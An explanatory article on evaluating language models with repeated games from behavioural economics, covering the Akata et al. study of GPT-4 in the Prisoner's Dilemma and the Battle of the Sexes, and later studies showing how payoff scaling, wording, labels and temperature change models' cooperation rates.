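# Testing language models with repeated games from behavioral economics

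## How a language model is made to play a repeated game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose outcome also depends on what other people choose. Traditionally, theorists work out what people would do if everyone were rational and selfish. In behavioral game theory, a branch of behavioral economics, experimenters measure what people actually do by having volunteers play simple games for money. The volunteers often depart from the theoretical solution, for instance by cooperating where a selfish player would not.

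Since 2023 researchers have put language models through the same games. The best-known example is *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They had models play against each other and against simple programmed players, and OpenAI's GPT-4 also played against people. The games are small enough to solve on paper, and the models' play can be compared with decades of human results. But a model receives only a text prompt, so its moves may reveal how it behaves toward others or may mostly reflect how the researchers worded and arranged the game.

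Earlier studies, as Akata and colleagues recount, used single-round games. Horton had the older model GPT-3 play the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum. Aher and colleagues did the same with the ultimatum game, in which the other player can refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. Both studies found that the prompt could make a model more or less self-interested. A single round cannot show whether a player retaliates, forgives or learns to take turns, because the players don't meet again.

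### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Akata and colleagues kept to 2×2 games, in which two players each choose between two options without seeing the other's choice. A payoff matrix is the table of points each player gets for every combination of choices. This is their matrix for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with player 1's points first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
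| Player 1 defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Suppose the players meet only once. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 10 points by defecting and 8 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 5 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and the same holds for player 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Each player gets 5 points, but both would get 8 if they cooperated.

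People still cooperate in about 37 percent of their decisions in one-shot dilemmas, according to Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. For this figure, Affonso cites Mengel (2018), *Risk and Temptation*, a meta-study of 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants.

The average is only a rough benchmark, because cooperation depends heavily on the payoffs. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested eight payoff matrices on students and online workers and found cooperation rates from 28 to 64 percent. A bigger gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection raised cooperation most reliably. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Heuer and Orland (2019) measured 75 percent cooperation among students in Potsdam, in a version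 where a lone defector earned 85 cents and mutual cooperators earned 75. A model that cooperates 60 percent of the time is therefore not necessarily more cooperative than people would be with the same payoffs.

### A known last round and an unknown one

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game several times and can react to earlier rounds. Akata and colleagues set ten rounds and told the players so, which gives the game a finite horizon. Fear of retaliation does not keep selfish players cooperating in such a game, because they can reason from the known last round back to the first, which is called backward induction.

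Nobody can retaliate after round 10, so two selfish players both defect and get 5 points each. In round 9, both know that round 10 will end in mutual defection whatever they do, so cooperating gains them nothing later and they defect again. The same argument applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1. Two players who reason this way, and expect each other to, get 50 points each over the game, whereas steady cooperation would have given them 80 each. The argument holds for any number of rounds, as long as both players know which round is the last.

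People do not play this way, although practice moves them toward it. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had students at New York University play 20 or 30 repeated games, with random rematching after each. In the eight-round version with the milder payoffs, 88 percent cooperated in the first round of the later games and 3 percent in the last round. Most players came to use threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates up to a certain round as long as the other does, then defects. The best reply to someone who plans to defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, so the first defection gradually came earlier as players gained experience. After 30 games, first-round cooperation had still not begun to fall.

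Cooperating early can also be a sound selfish bet. Embrey and colleagues compare two simple plans, always defecting and grim trigger, which is to cooperate until the other player defects once and then defect for good. With the matrix above and ten rounds, two grim-trigger players earn 80 each. Someone who always defects earns 55 against grim trigger (10 once, then 5 nine times) and leaves the other with 45. Two constant defectors earn 50 each. If p is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, then choosing it oneself is at least as good as always defecting when

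80p + 45(1 − p) ≥ 55p + 50(1 − p),

which works out at p ≥ 1/6. A selfish player who thinks that one partner in six will reciprocate already has a reason to open with cooperation. (For the mild eight-round game in New York the corresponding figure is 0.19, so the two games are about equally inviting.) First-round cooperation by a model is therefore weak evidence of generosity. Cooperation in round 10 is much harder to explain by self-interest.

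The New York figures come from practiced players. A model usually starts each game with no record of earlier ones, so people's first attempts are a closer comparison. In three older ten-round experiments whose data Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed, first-time players cooperated 36 to 61 percent of the time in round 1 and 14 to 22 percent in round 10. Affonso gives 10 to 20 percent as the usual human rate for the last round. That fits beginners better than experienced players, whose last-round rate was 12 percent or less in most of these experiments.

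Backward induction needs a last round to start from. In a game with an indefinite horizon the players know only how likely another round is. Call this probability δ. It works as a discount factor, because points in later rounds count for less when those rounds may never come. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. Cooperating in every round is then worth 8 + 8δ + 8δ² + …, or 8/(1 − δ). Defecting now is worth 10 once and 5 in each later round, or 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

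8/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 8 ≥ 10 − 5δ, and so δ ≥ (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4.

At a continuation probability of 0.4 or above, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium, and so are two tit-for-tat players, who cooperate first and then copy the other's last move. Constant mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, so the theory no longer picks out a single right way to play. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), a study of people playing against a chatbot, uses a continuation probability of 0.80, well above the threshold of 0.35 implied by its own payoffs. Akata and colleagues mainly used games with a known end, where constant defection is the textbook answer.

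### The Battle of the Sexes

The second game, the Battle of the Sexes, is about coordination. Both players want to choose the same option, but they prefer different ones. In the traditional story, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one would rather watch football and the other ballet.

| | Player 2 chooses football | Player 2 chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
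| Player 1 chooses ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both players going to the football is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to the ballet, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. The payoffs give the players no reason to settle on one equilibrium rather than the other. Both get nothing if each insists on their own favorite or each gives way to the other.

In another equilibrium, both players choose at random. Let q be the probability that player 2 chooses football. Player 1 then expects 10q points from football and 7(1 − q) from ballet, and will only randomize if these are equal, which requires q = 7/17. Player 2 therefore chooses ballet, player 2's favorite, with probability 10/17. By symmetry, player 1 chooses football with probability 10/17. The two match in slightly under half of the rounds, and each earns an average of 70/17, or about 4.1, points a round, which is less than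 the 7 a player would get by always giving in to a stubborn partner.

Players do far better by alternating between football and ballet, which earns each of them an average of 8.5 points a round. Akata and colleagues report from earlier work that people in experiments often converge on this pattern. A fixed alternation meets the definition of an equilibrium, though they describe turn-taking as "not a straightforward equilibrium". Every round is one of the two matching outcomes, so neither player can gain by breaking the pattern, even when both know which round is last. Arriving at the pattern is hard because the players cannot talk. A player who always chooses their favorite against a partner who alternates will match every second round and average 5 points.

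### From payoff matrix to prompt

A language model takes in text and produces text, so the researchers have to write the game out. Akata and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They turned each cell of the matrix into a sentence of the form "if you choose this and the other player chooses that, you win so many points and the other player so many". The words "cooperate", "defect", "football" and "ballet" do not appear. The options have neutral letters, J and F, so that the model cannot simply react to a familiar label.
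2. They joined these rules to a record of the rounds so far and a question asking for the next choice. The prompt also states that the game lasts ten rounds with the same player. Each of the two models gets its own version, in which it is "you".
3. They took a single token as the answer. A token is the unit of text in which a model writes, here one letter. The model assigns a probability to J and another to F, and the more probable letter counts as its move.
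4. They worked out the points, added the result to both records, and sent the longer prompts for the next round.

If the model chooses J and the other player chooses F in round 1 of the Battle of the Sexes, they fail to match, and the model's prompt for round 2 includes both choices and the fact that both players won nothing.

The model has no memory of earlier rounds beyond what is in its prompt. In round 7, it receives a description of what "you" did in rounds 1 to 6, and it would give the same answer if the researchers had invented that history. Any behavior that looks like a grudge or learning must therefore come from reading that description.

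The way a model's answer is chosen also affects the results. Akata and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's output, to zero. A model that gives defection a 51% probability and cooperation 49% therefore defects every time it gets that prompt. Affonso built on the same three-part prompt but set the temperature to 1, so that models sometimes choose the less probable option, and let them write out their reasoning before choosing. Affonso also drew the letters from six pairs, shuffled the order of the options, and ran five trials per pairing for most models but only one for the nine frontier models. Cooperation rates from the two set-ups therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

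Some models could not play the games. Akata and colleagues tried MPT, Falcon and the smaller versions of Llama 2, all open models of that period, but left them out of the main experiments because they picked whichever option came first in the prompt more than 95 percent of the time.

The other player can also be a scripted opponent, a hand-coded player that follows a fixed rule, so the researcher knows exactly what the model is responding to. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Akata and colleagues wrote one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that defects in the first round and cooperates in every later round. For the Battle of the Sexes, they wrote two that each stick to one option and one that alternates, as people tend to.

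### Inferring a strategy from the moves

A cooperation rate of 50 percent could come from a player who cooperates for five rounds and then stops, or from one who retaliates now and then. To tell such players apart, researchers split the rate according to what the other player did in the round before. The simple strategies would give these values:

| Strategy | Cooperation after the other cooperated | Cooperation after the other defected |
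|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 100% until the first defection, then 0% | 0% |
| Always defect | 0% | 0% |

Affonso reports 92.8 and 4.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and calls this close to tit-for-tat. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, at 2.1 and 1.0 percent, defected almost regardless of what its partner did. Affonso labels Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at 83.6 and 0.3 percent, a "grudge-holder" and compares it with grim trigger because it practically never cooperated after a defection. The comparison is doubtful, because strict tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection either. The two strategies differ once the other player returns to cooperating, which can be tested with a scripted opponent that defects only once. Tit-for-tat punishes for one round and then cooperates again, while grim trigger defects for the rest of the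 game.

Anwar and Georgalos make the comparison systematic with the Strategy Frequency Estimation Method, which they credit to Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011). The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that each player follows one of them but occasionally makes a mistake. Let β be the probability that a player makes the move the strategy prescribes. If a player's moves match a candidate strategy in m rounds and differ from it in e rounds, the likelihood of those moves under that strategy is β^m × (1 − β)^e.

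Against the opponent that defects once, GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and then defected nine times. Grim trigger prescribes all ten of these moves, always defecting prescribes nine, and tit-for-tat prescribes only two. With β at 0.9, the likelihoods are about 0.35 for grim trigger, 0.04 for always defecting and less than one in a hundred million for tit-for-tat. For a group of players, the method weights each candidate's likelihood by the share of players assumed to use it, then searches for the shares and the value of β that make the full set of records most probable.

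The result can only include strategies on the list of candidates. Those candidates can only be distinguished if the games include situations in which they would choose different moves. When both players cooperate throughout, always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger fit the record equally well. Anwar and Georgalos give this caveat about their own estimates, because few games in their experiment departed from mutual cooperation.

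## The Akata study and the case for testing models with games

A pattern of play is better evidence about a model if it appears in many different games. Akata and colleagues therefore began with 144 games from six families of 2×2 games. The players were OpenAI's GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, Anthropic's Claude 2, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Newer models replaced all five long ago, so the results are now of historical interest, but the study is still a full worked example of the method.

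The published paper reports 1,224 ten-round matches, which does not quite fit the rest of its design. Its five models make 25 pairings if each plays every model, including itself, in both roles. But 1,224 is 136 games times nine pairings, which is the number of pairings for three models. The 2023 preprint had three models, so the figure was probably carried over from it.

A model's score was the number of points it won, divided by the most it could have won if both players had done whatever suited that model best. The averages were:

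| Family | What the games have in common | GPT-4 | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | Each player's best option also suits the other | 0.992 | 0.878–0.988 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma family | Defecting pays individually, but both do better by cooperating | 0.871 | 0.731–0.841 |
| Unfair | One player can always come out ahead | 0.836 | 0.641–0.833 |
| Cyclic | No pair of choices is stable | 0.806 | 0.634–0.793 |
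| Biased | Both want to match but prefer different options | 0.798 | 0.629–0.794 |
| Second-best | Both fare better by settling for their second-best payoff | 0.763 | 0.473–0.735 |

GPT-4 came first in every family of games, though its overall lead over Claude 2 was only a fifth of a standard deviation. Akata and colleagues conclude that the models do well in games that reward self-interest and worse when they have to coordinate.

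The scoring rule makes that comparison shaky. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, a player who defects for ten rounds against a constant cooperator scores 1.00, while two steady cooperators score 0.80 each. A high score can therefore come from exploiting the other player. In the Battle of the Sexes, two perfect turn-takers score 0.85 each, and neither could get more without the other getting less. GPT-4's 0.798 in the biased games may therefore be close to what a fair, well-coordinated pair would score, though this comparison is rough because payoffs varied within the families. The better evidence comes from two games that the researchers then examined move by move.

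### The opponent that defects once

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated for all ten rounds with every partner that did the same: the scripted cooperator, Llama 2, text-davinci-002 and another copy of GPT-4. But it defected nine times in a row against the scripted opponent that defects only once. Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 "particularly unforgiving and selfish".

Whether that was bad play depends on whose points one counts. In round 1 GPT-4 got nothing and its opponent got 10. The rest depends on what GPT-4 did next:

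| GPT-4's play | GPT-4 | Opponent | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates once, then defects (what it did) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Cooperates throughout | 72 | 82 | 154 |
| Defects throughout | 95 | 5 | 100 |

GPT-4 never cooperated again, which gained it 18 points but lowered the pair's combined score by 54. This opponent never retaliates, so a player with a grudge and a player who only wants the most points would both defect from round 2 onward, which makes them indistinguishable in this test.

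Against an opponent that defects once and then plays tit-for-tat, holding a grudge would lower a player's score. A player who defects from round 2 onward gets 10 points once and 5 in each of the eight remaining rounds, for a total of 50, while one who goes back to cooperating gets 72. A model that held a grudge anyway could not be doing it for the points.

Akata and colleagues acknowledge that defection can be the best choice here, and they tried two changes to the prompt. In one version, they told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which was the most profitable play. Since GPT-4 could use this information, failure to understand the opponent does not explain the defections.

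In the other version, they told GPT-4 that the other player can make mistakes, and it started cooperating again. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had found that people also forgive more readily when they know this, although they studied games without a fixed end. A player loses 2 points a round by forgiving this opponent, so one interested only in points would have ignored the hint. The result fits the idea that GPT-4 had been treating the first defection as a sign of bad intentions. It also fits the simpler explanation that mentioning mistakes in the prompt suggests to the model that it should excuse them.

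In other experiments, GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round of a game, or when the researchers varied the probability of another round. People often cooperate more when further rounds are likely. Akata and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be unable to use backward induction or plan long-term, because its training consisted of predicting the next token.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the description of GPT-4 as selfish. A selfish player would at least have defected against the constant cooperator in round 10. Eric Schulz, a co-author of the study, said in *AI Meets Game Theory*, Helmholtz Munich's announcement of the results, that the AI sometimes "seemed almost too rational for its own good". But two rational, selfish players would defect from the start of a ten-round game, and GPT-4 cooperated with its own copy to the end. Without hints about the opponent, its play looks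 more like grim trigger, a fixed rule of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting in every later round. This rule matches the textbook solution only after the other player has defected.

### Insisting on football

The results from the Battle of the Sexes are easier to interpret, because GPT-4's play lost it points. GPT-4 chose football, its preferred option, in every round against the scripted turn-taker, which also opened with football. They matched in five of the ten rounds, which gave GPT-4 50 points and the opponent 35. If GPT-4 had alternated with it, each would have earned 85.

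Stubbornness can be a sensible way to bargain if the other player soon gives in. GPT-4 would have earned more by insisting on football than by taking turns if it had missed only one round (90 points), but less if it had missed two (80 points). By the end of round 4 the opponent had chosen ballet twice, so GPT-4 could no longer do better by insisting than by taking turns.

GPT-4 did sometimes give way to the other player. It matched a scripted opponent that always chose ballet in 60 percent of the rounds, but it had trouble coordinating with one that alternated between options.

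Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had failed to notice the alternation by asking it to predict the other player's next move. Its predictions were correct from round 5 onward. When they presented the same game as a match between two outsiders and asked for player 2's next move, its predictions were correct from round 3. GPT-4 could therefore pick up the pattern from the record in its prompt, but its own choices did not reflect that pattern.

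The payoffs were another possible cause. The researchers changed them step by step until GPT-4 had more to gain from ballet than from football. GPT-4 never alternated, but went from always choosing one option to always choosing the other.

### How far the results survived rewording

Akata and colleagues use the term behavioral signature for a pattern of play that is characteristic of a model and persists across prompts. To test for this persistence in both games, they shuffled the order of the options, used other pairs of letters, and expressed the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. These changes are invariance tests, because they leave the game the same and so should not affect play. The researchers also wrote two cover stories, about a cooking competition and a collaborative project. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, they added explicit goals, lengthened the games and described the outcomes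 in words.

In the Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 chose its preferred option every time in all combinations of letters and units, and matched the turn-taker in exactly half of the rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against the opponent that defects once, both players cooperated in at most 10 percent of rounds in all but two combinations, both of which used coins. Akata and colleagues conclude that the unwillingness to forgive did not come from any particular feature of the prompts. The checks mostly support this, but whether a payoff is in coins or points should make no difference, and in two cases it did, so the evidence is stronger for GPT-4's refusal to take turns than for its unwillingness to forgive.

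### Social chain-of-thought

If GPT-4 could predict the other player's move but did not use its prediction, adding the prediction to the prompt might help. Akata and colleagues call this social chain-of-thought. They first ask the model what the other player will do next, then ask it to choose its own move given that answer. This makes the decision easy in the Battle of the Sexes, because once the prompt contains the prediction "ballet" (written as a neutral letter), the model is choosing between 7 points and none.

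With this extra step, GPT-4 began to alternate from round 5. It matched the turn-taker in eight rounds, five at the football and three at the ballet, and so scored 71 points instead of 50.

The same reasoning does not support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting earns more in that round whichever move the model predicts. A player has reason to cooperate only if it also considers later rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) works this out formally and tests it with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model, in games of at least 200 rounds. The prompt described a cooperative strategy and encouraged each copy to expect the other to follow it. In rounds 190 to 200 of the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs using social chain-of-thought were on the cooperative path 0 percent of the time, compared with 99.5 percent for pairs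 using a procedure that guessed the other player's whole strategy and compared plans for future rounds.

It is also somewhat unclear why social chain-of-thought helps when it does. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested it in an inspection game, where an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. Models played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that adapted to their choices. Social chain-of-thought raised the earnings of all three models given this prompt: DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1. Yet only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's moves better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were worse.

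Accurate prediction cannot explain all of that improvement. Without social chain-of-thought, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 shirked in more than 95 percent of rounds, which made them easy to anticipate. With it, they varied their choices far more, and the groups in the experiment that switched more often tended to earn more. GPT-4 was similarly repetitive in always choosing football, so the prompt may have helped there partly by breaking the repetition. The benefits also depend on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, DeepSeek earned no more overall with social chain-of-thought than without it, although it did better against the more sophisticated opponents.

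Akata and colleagues propose building a prediction step like this into models to improve their dealings with people. Later models may not need a separate step. Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, earned about as much as people in the inspection game without being told to predict anything.

### The experiment with people

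A scripted turn-taker is a crude substitute for a person, so Akata and colleagues also had GPT-4 play against 195 people recruited online. Each participant played ten rounds of each game, with the games in random order. One group faced plain GPT-4 in both games, and the other faced GPT-4 with social chain-of-thought. GPT-4 started the second game with no record of the first. Participants earned £3 plus a bonus of up to £2 based on their points. They had to answer questions about the rules correctly before starting, and the researchers excluded 21 players who took more than 20 seconds over a choice.

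None of the participants played against a person, although they had read in the instructions that the other player might be a person or an artificial agent. After each game, they guessed which it had been.

The table gives the estimated effect of social chain-of-thought on each outcome. A positive coefficient means a higher value with social chain-of-thought. Coefficients for scores are on a different scale from those for yes-or-no outcomes, so their sizes are not directly comparable. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none.

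| Outcome | Coefficient | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes: participant's average score | 0.74 | 80.6 |
| Battle of the Sexes: both chose the same option | 0.33 | 13.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: participant's average score | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: both cooperated | 0.24 | 6.5 |
| Participant guessed that the other player was human | 0.54 | 17.6 |

The clearest gain was in the Battle of the Sexes, where people coordinated with GPT-4 more often and earned more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but participants' scores did not measurably change. The Bayes factor for the score difference was 0.2, which means the data are five times more probable if there is no effect than if there is one. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.31 to 0.51, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

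Participants also took GPT-4 for a person more often when it used social chain-of-thought. Elif Akata said in Helmholtz Munich's announcement that people "often couldn't tell they were playing with an AI". But the experiment had no pairs of human players, so it is unknown how often participants would have recognized a real person or how well two people would have coordinated. The experiment compared two ways of prompting GPT-4, and random assignment makes its evidence on that comparison fairly strong.

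### Why researchers use games

Akata and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it is narrow. They used only 2×2 games, mostly with a known last round, and tested people in just two of them. They suggest testing games with a range of choices, such as the trust game, and games with more than two players, in which groups of models could cooperate or exploit each other. They would also like to ask models to describe their strategies and compare the descriptions with the models' moves.

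Their first argument for games is that they give the experimenter control over everything the model sees and every move the other player makes. Game theory also provides a benchmark. The best reply to a player who takes turns in a fixed pattern is known exactly, so the 35 points GPT-4 lost are an objective measure of its error. People can play the same game with the same payoffs, which allows a direct comparison with the model.

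Sohail and colleagues also argue against the usual alternative, which is to give a model a short story and ask what one of the characters believes. Models often do well on these stories but fail when researchers make simple changes to them, so the right answers may come from shallow cues in the text. In a game, the model has to act on its view of the other player, and the experimenter can vary how many steps ahead that player reasons.

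Researchers can also use games to test an explanation by changing one thing and playing again. GPT-4 might have chosen football ten times in a row because it missed the pattern, or because it saw the pattern and didn't use it. The prediction test counted against the first explanation. Social chain-of-thought then gave GPT-4 its own prediction, with no new facts about its opponent, and GPT-4 began to take turns.

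## The case that results depend on the prompt and the procedure

Researchers can also test the method itself by changing one detail that doesn't alter the game and playing again. GPT-4 passed most of these invariance tests when Akata and colleagues ran them, but later studies with other models found larger failures. Skeptics conclude that a cooperation rate describes a model together with one prompt and one way of recording answers, rather than the model alone.

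### Multiplying the payoffs

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by the same positive number. The payoffs are penalties, so each player tries to keep their own low. If both players cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 6 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10.

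If a player expects the other to cooperate with probability p, the expected penalty is 2p + 10(1 − p) for cooperating and 6(1 − p) for defecting. The penalty for defecting is lower by 4 − 2p, which is always positive, so defecting is the better choice in any single round. Multiplying all the penalties by a positive number λ changes the difference to λ(4 − 2p), which is still positive, so defecting remains the better choice.

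Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change the conditions for cooperation in a repeated game, because they depend on ratios of differences between payoffs. If Akata and colleagues' payoffs were a hundred times as large, for example, the threshold for the probability of another round would still be (1,000 − 800)/(1,000 − 500) = 0.4.

Five models each played ten-round games against a copy of themselves, at ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000 and in five languages. One line in the prompt told each player that it was either cooperative or selfish. There were four pairings of these personas and ten repetitions of each combination, for a total of 10,000 games. The table gives each model's lowest and highest cooperation rate across the ten scales. The last two columns give the effect, in percentage points, of replacing "selfish" with "cooperative".

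| Model | Lowest | Highest | Persona effect, scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Persona effect, larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

The highest and lowest of ten averages always differ somewhat by chance, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times. Differences as large as the real ones almost never appeared, even for Claude. Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at the smallest scale and the most cooperative at scale 2. Some comparisons held at every scale, since Gemini at its lowest still cooperated more than Claude at its highest.

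Strangely, at the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeds 1, all five models cooperated more when the persona prompt called them selfish. Claude's average cooperation rate was fairly flat across scales, but the effect of the persona reversed. At the small scales, its rates work out at about 50 percent as a "selfish" player and 28 percent as a "cooperative" one. At the larger scales, they are about 32 and 52 percent.

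A flaw in the prompt may explain part of this. The game is set in a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect could mean one who helps the police. Han and colleagues consider this the most likely reason Qwen and Grok responded to the personas in reverse at every scale. This ambiguity does not explain why Claude and Gemini switched when the numbers got larger.

The personas also complicate the main result, because every player had one. The mathematics assumes that a player cares only about the penalties. If a player also had a fixed reason to cooperate, such as a wish to act as instructed, that reason could outweigh small penalties but not large ones. A single fixed reason should move cooperation in only one direction as the scale grows, yet Grok's cooperation rate was 82 percent at scale 0.25, 63 percent at 0.5, 91 percent at 2 and 65 percent at 100.

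Differences between languages may also come from a translation mistake, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts describe penalties but tell the player to maximize a reward. The mistake cannot explain the effect of scale within a language, and four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English.

People also respond to stakes, so it may be unreasonable to expect models to behave identically at every payoff scale. In the human experiments that Han and colleagues review, however, the effects are usually modest and appear when the sums are large relative to people's income. In the model experiments nobody was paid, and much of the change came at or below a scale of 1. The way the payoffs are written may also affect the results, because models encounter fractional payoffs less often and split them into different tokens. In a small check with Gemini, however, adding a decimal place changed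 cooperation by about one percentage point, compared with ten points for a tenfold change in size.

### Telling the same game in other words

Changing the story around a game can affect play even more than changing the units. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) took approximate cooperation rates from the charts of a 2024 experiment by Lorè and Heydari. GPT-4 never cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma set in a business meeting, but cooperated 99 percent of the time when the story was about friends looking for a compromise. The rates were 3 and 91 percent for Llama 2, and 9 and 32 percent for GPT-3.5. These models are long out of date.

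Changing the story around a game is not a strict invariance test. A story about friends suggests what the other player is likely to do, so a sensible player might respond to it. Liberman, Samuels and Ross found that people's cooperation in the same dilemma depended on whether its name suggested a community or a market.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests built on game theory, found that adding explicit payoffs to a realistic story raised the share of equilibrium choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the game of Chicken by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models. The share of choices that were best for both players together fell by 10.6 points. A payoff table may therefore make models look more self-interested than they would be in an ordinary situation with the same incentives.

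The language of the prompt can also affect how cooperation develops. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) compares English and Vietnamese versions of a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. Cooperation fell faster in the Vietnamese version. The proposed explanation is that English prompts evoke stronger norms of fairness, but this is speculative, and small differences in translation could also explain the result.

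Some models are less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) used a bluffing game in which each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. They described the rules in three ways, as a story, in formal language and as a bare list of payoffs. On rounds where the model's number was 3 or lower, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58 or 59 percent of the time in all three versions, while GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 percent of the time in the story version and about 66 percent in the other two.

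The first release of that study reported no bluffing in the reworded versions because the analysis software looked for the history of play in a part of the log that those versions lacked, and recorded a zero when it found nothing. Pechon-Elkins and Chun discovered the error by checking the original transcripts. The corrected comparison still has a weakness, because only the story version uses the word "bluff" and includes an example of bluffing.

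### Famous games and recognizable tests

The Prisoner's Dilemma appears often in textbooks and on websites, so a model might repeat what it has read instead of responding to the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, disguised the game step by step. The table shows how often the first player cooperated over 50 rounds when the models answered without reasoning first.

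| Version of the game | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named, with the equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium no longer stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Presented as a neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, different payoffs for the same game | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Options called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

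The three larger models' cooperation depended on an option being called "Cooperate", and neither the game's name nor its payoffs mattered much. The smallest model defected almost every time when the prompt named the game, but not when the prompt presented the same payoffs as a neutral task, so its apparently rational play depended on the familiar presentation.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 new 2×2 games at random, with neutral labels. In the six that were social dilemmas, the larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 percent of the time. The larger models were not good strategists either, with Qwen 2.5 72B playing close to an equilibrium in 42 percent of the 48 games and Llama 3 70B in none.

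This is fairly direct evidence that familiar wording can determine play, but it does not establish that the models were reciting. The word "cooperate" has an ordinary meaning that might influence a person too. Akata and colleagues avoided this problem by using letters as labels. A model could still recognize the game from its payoffs, and asking it to name the game after playing would be a simple check.

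These studies offer less evidence on whether models recognize the game as a test. In *GT-HarmBench*, models may shift toward self-interest because they recognize a game theory exercise and give the textbook answer. Equally, they may give more weight to their own payoffs when they see them as numbers. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the signs of a test while keeping the payoffs visible.

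### How an answer becomes a data point

At temperature 0, a hundred identical games provide no more information than one, and only changing the prompt or the opponent adds any. The choice of temperature can also change the result substantially. In one of the randomly generated dilemmas, Qwen 2.5 72B cooperated 98 percent of the time at temperature 0 but only 1 percent at 0.7.

At a higher temperature, repeated runs of the same game can differ, but they are all samples from one model with one prompt, so a hundred runs are not equivalent to a hundred different people. More runs give a more precise estimate of the cooperation rate for that prompt, but they don't make it more likely that the rate holds for another prompt. When the answer is a single token, researchers can record the probability of each option, which preserves information that is lost when they record only the more probable one.

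A one-token answer also prevents a standard model from writing out its reasoning. In the named Prisoner's Dilemma, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that Llama 3 70B went from always cooperating to almost never cooperating when it reasoned step by step. Cooperation by the two larger Qwen models fell from 100 percent to averages of very roughly 15 and 22 percent. An agent that will reason before acting should also reason in the test, though neither format reveals the model's "true" inclination.

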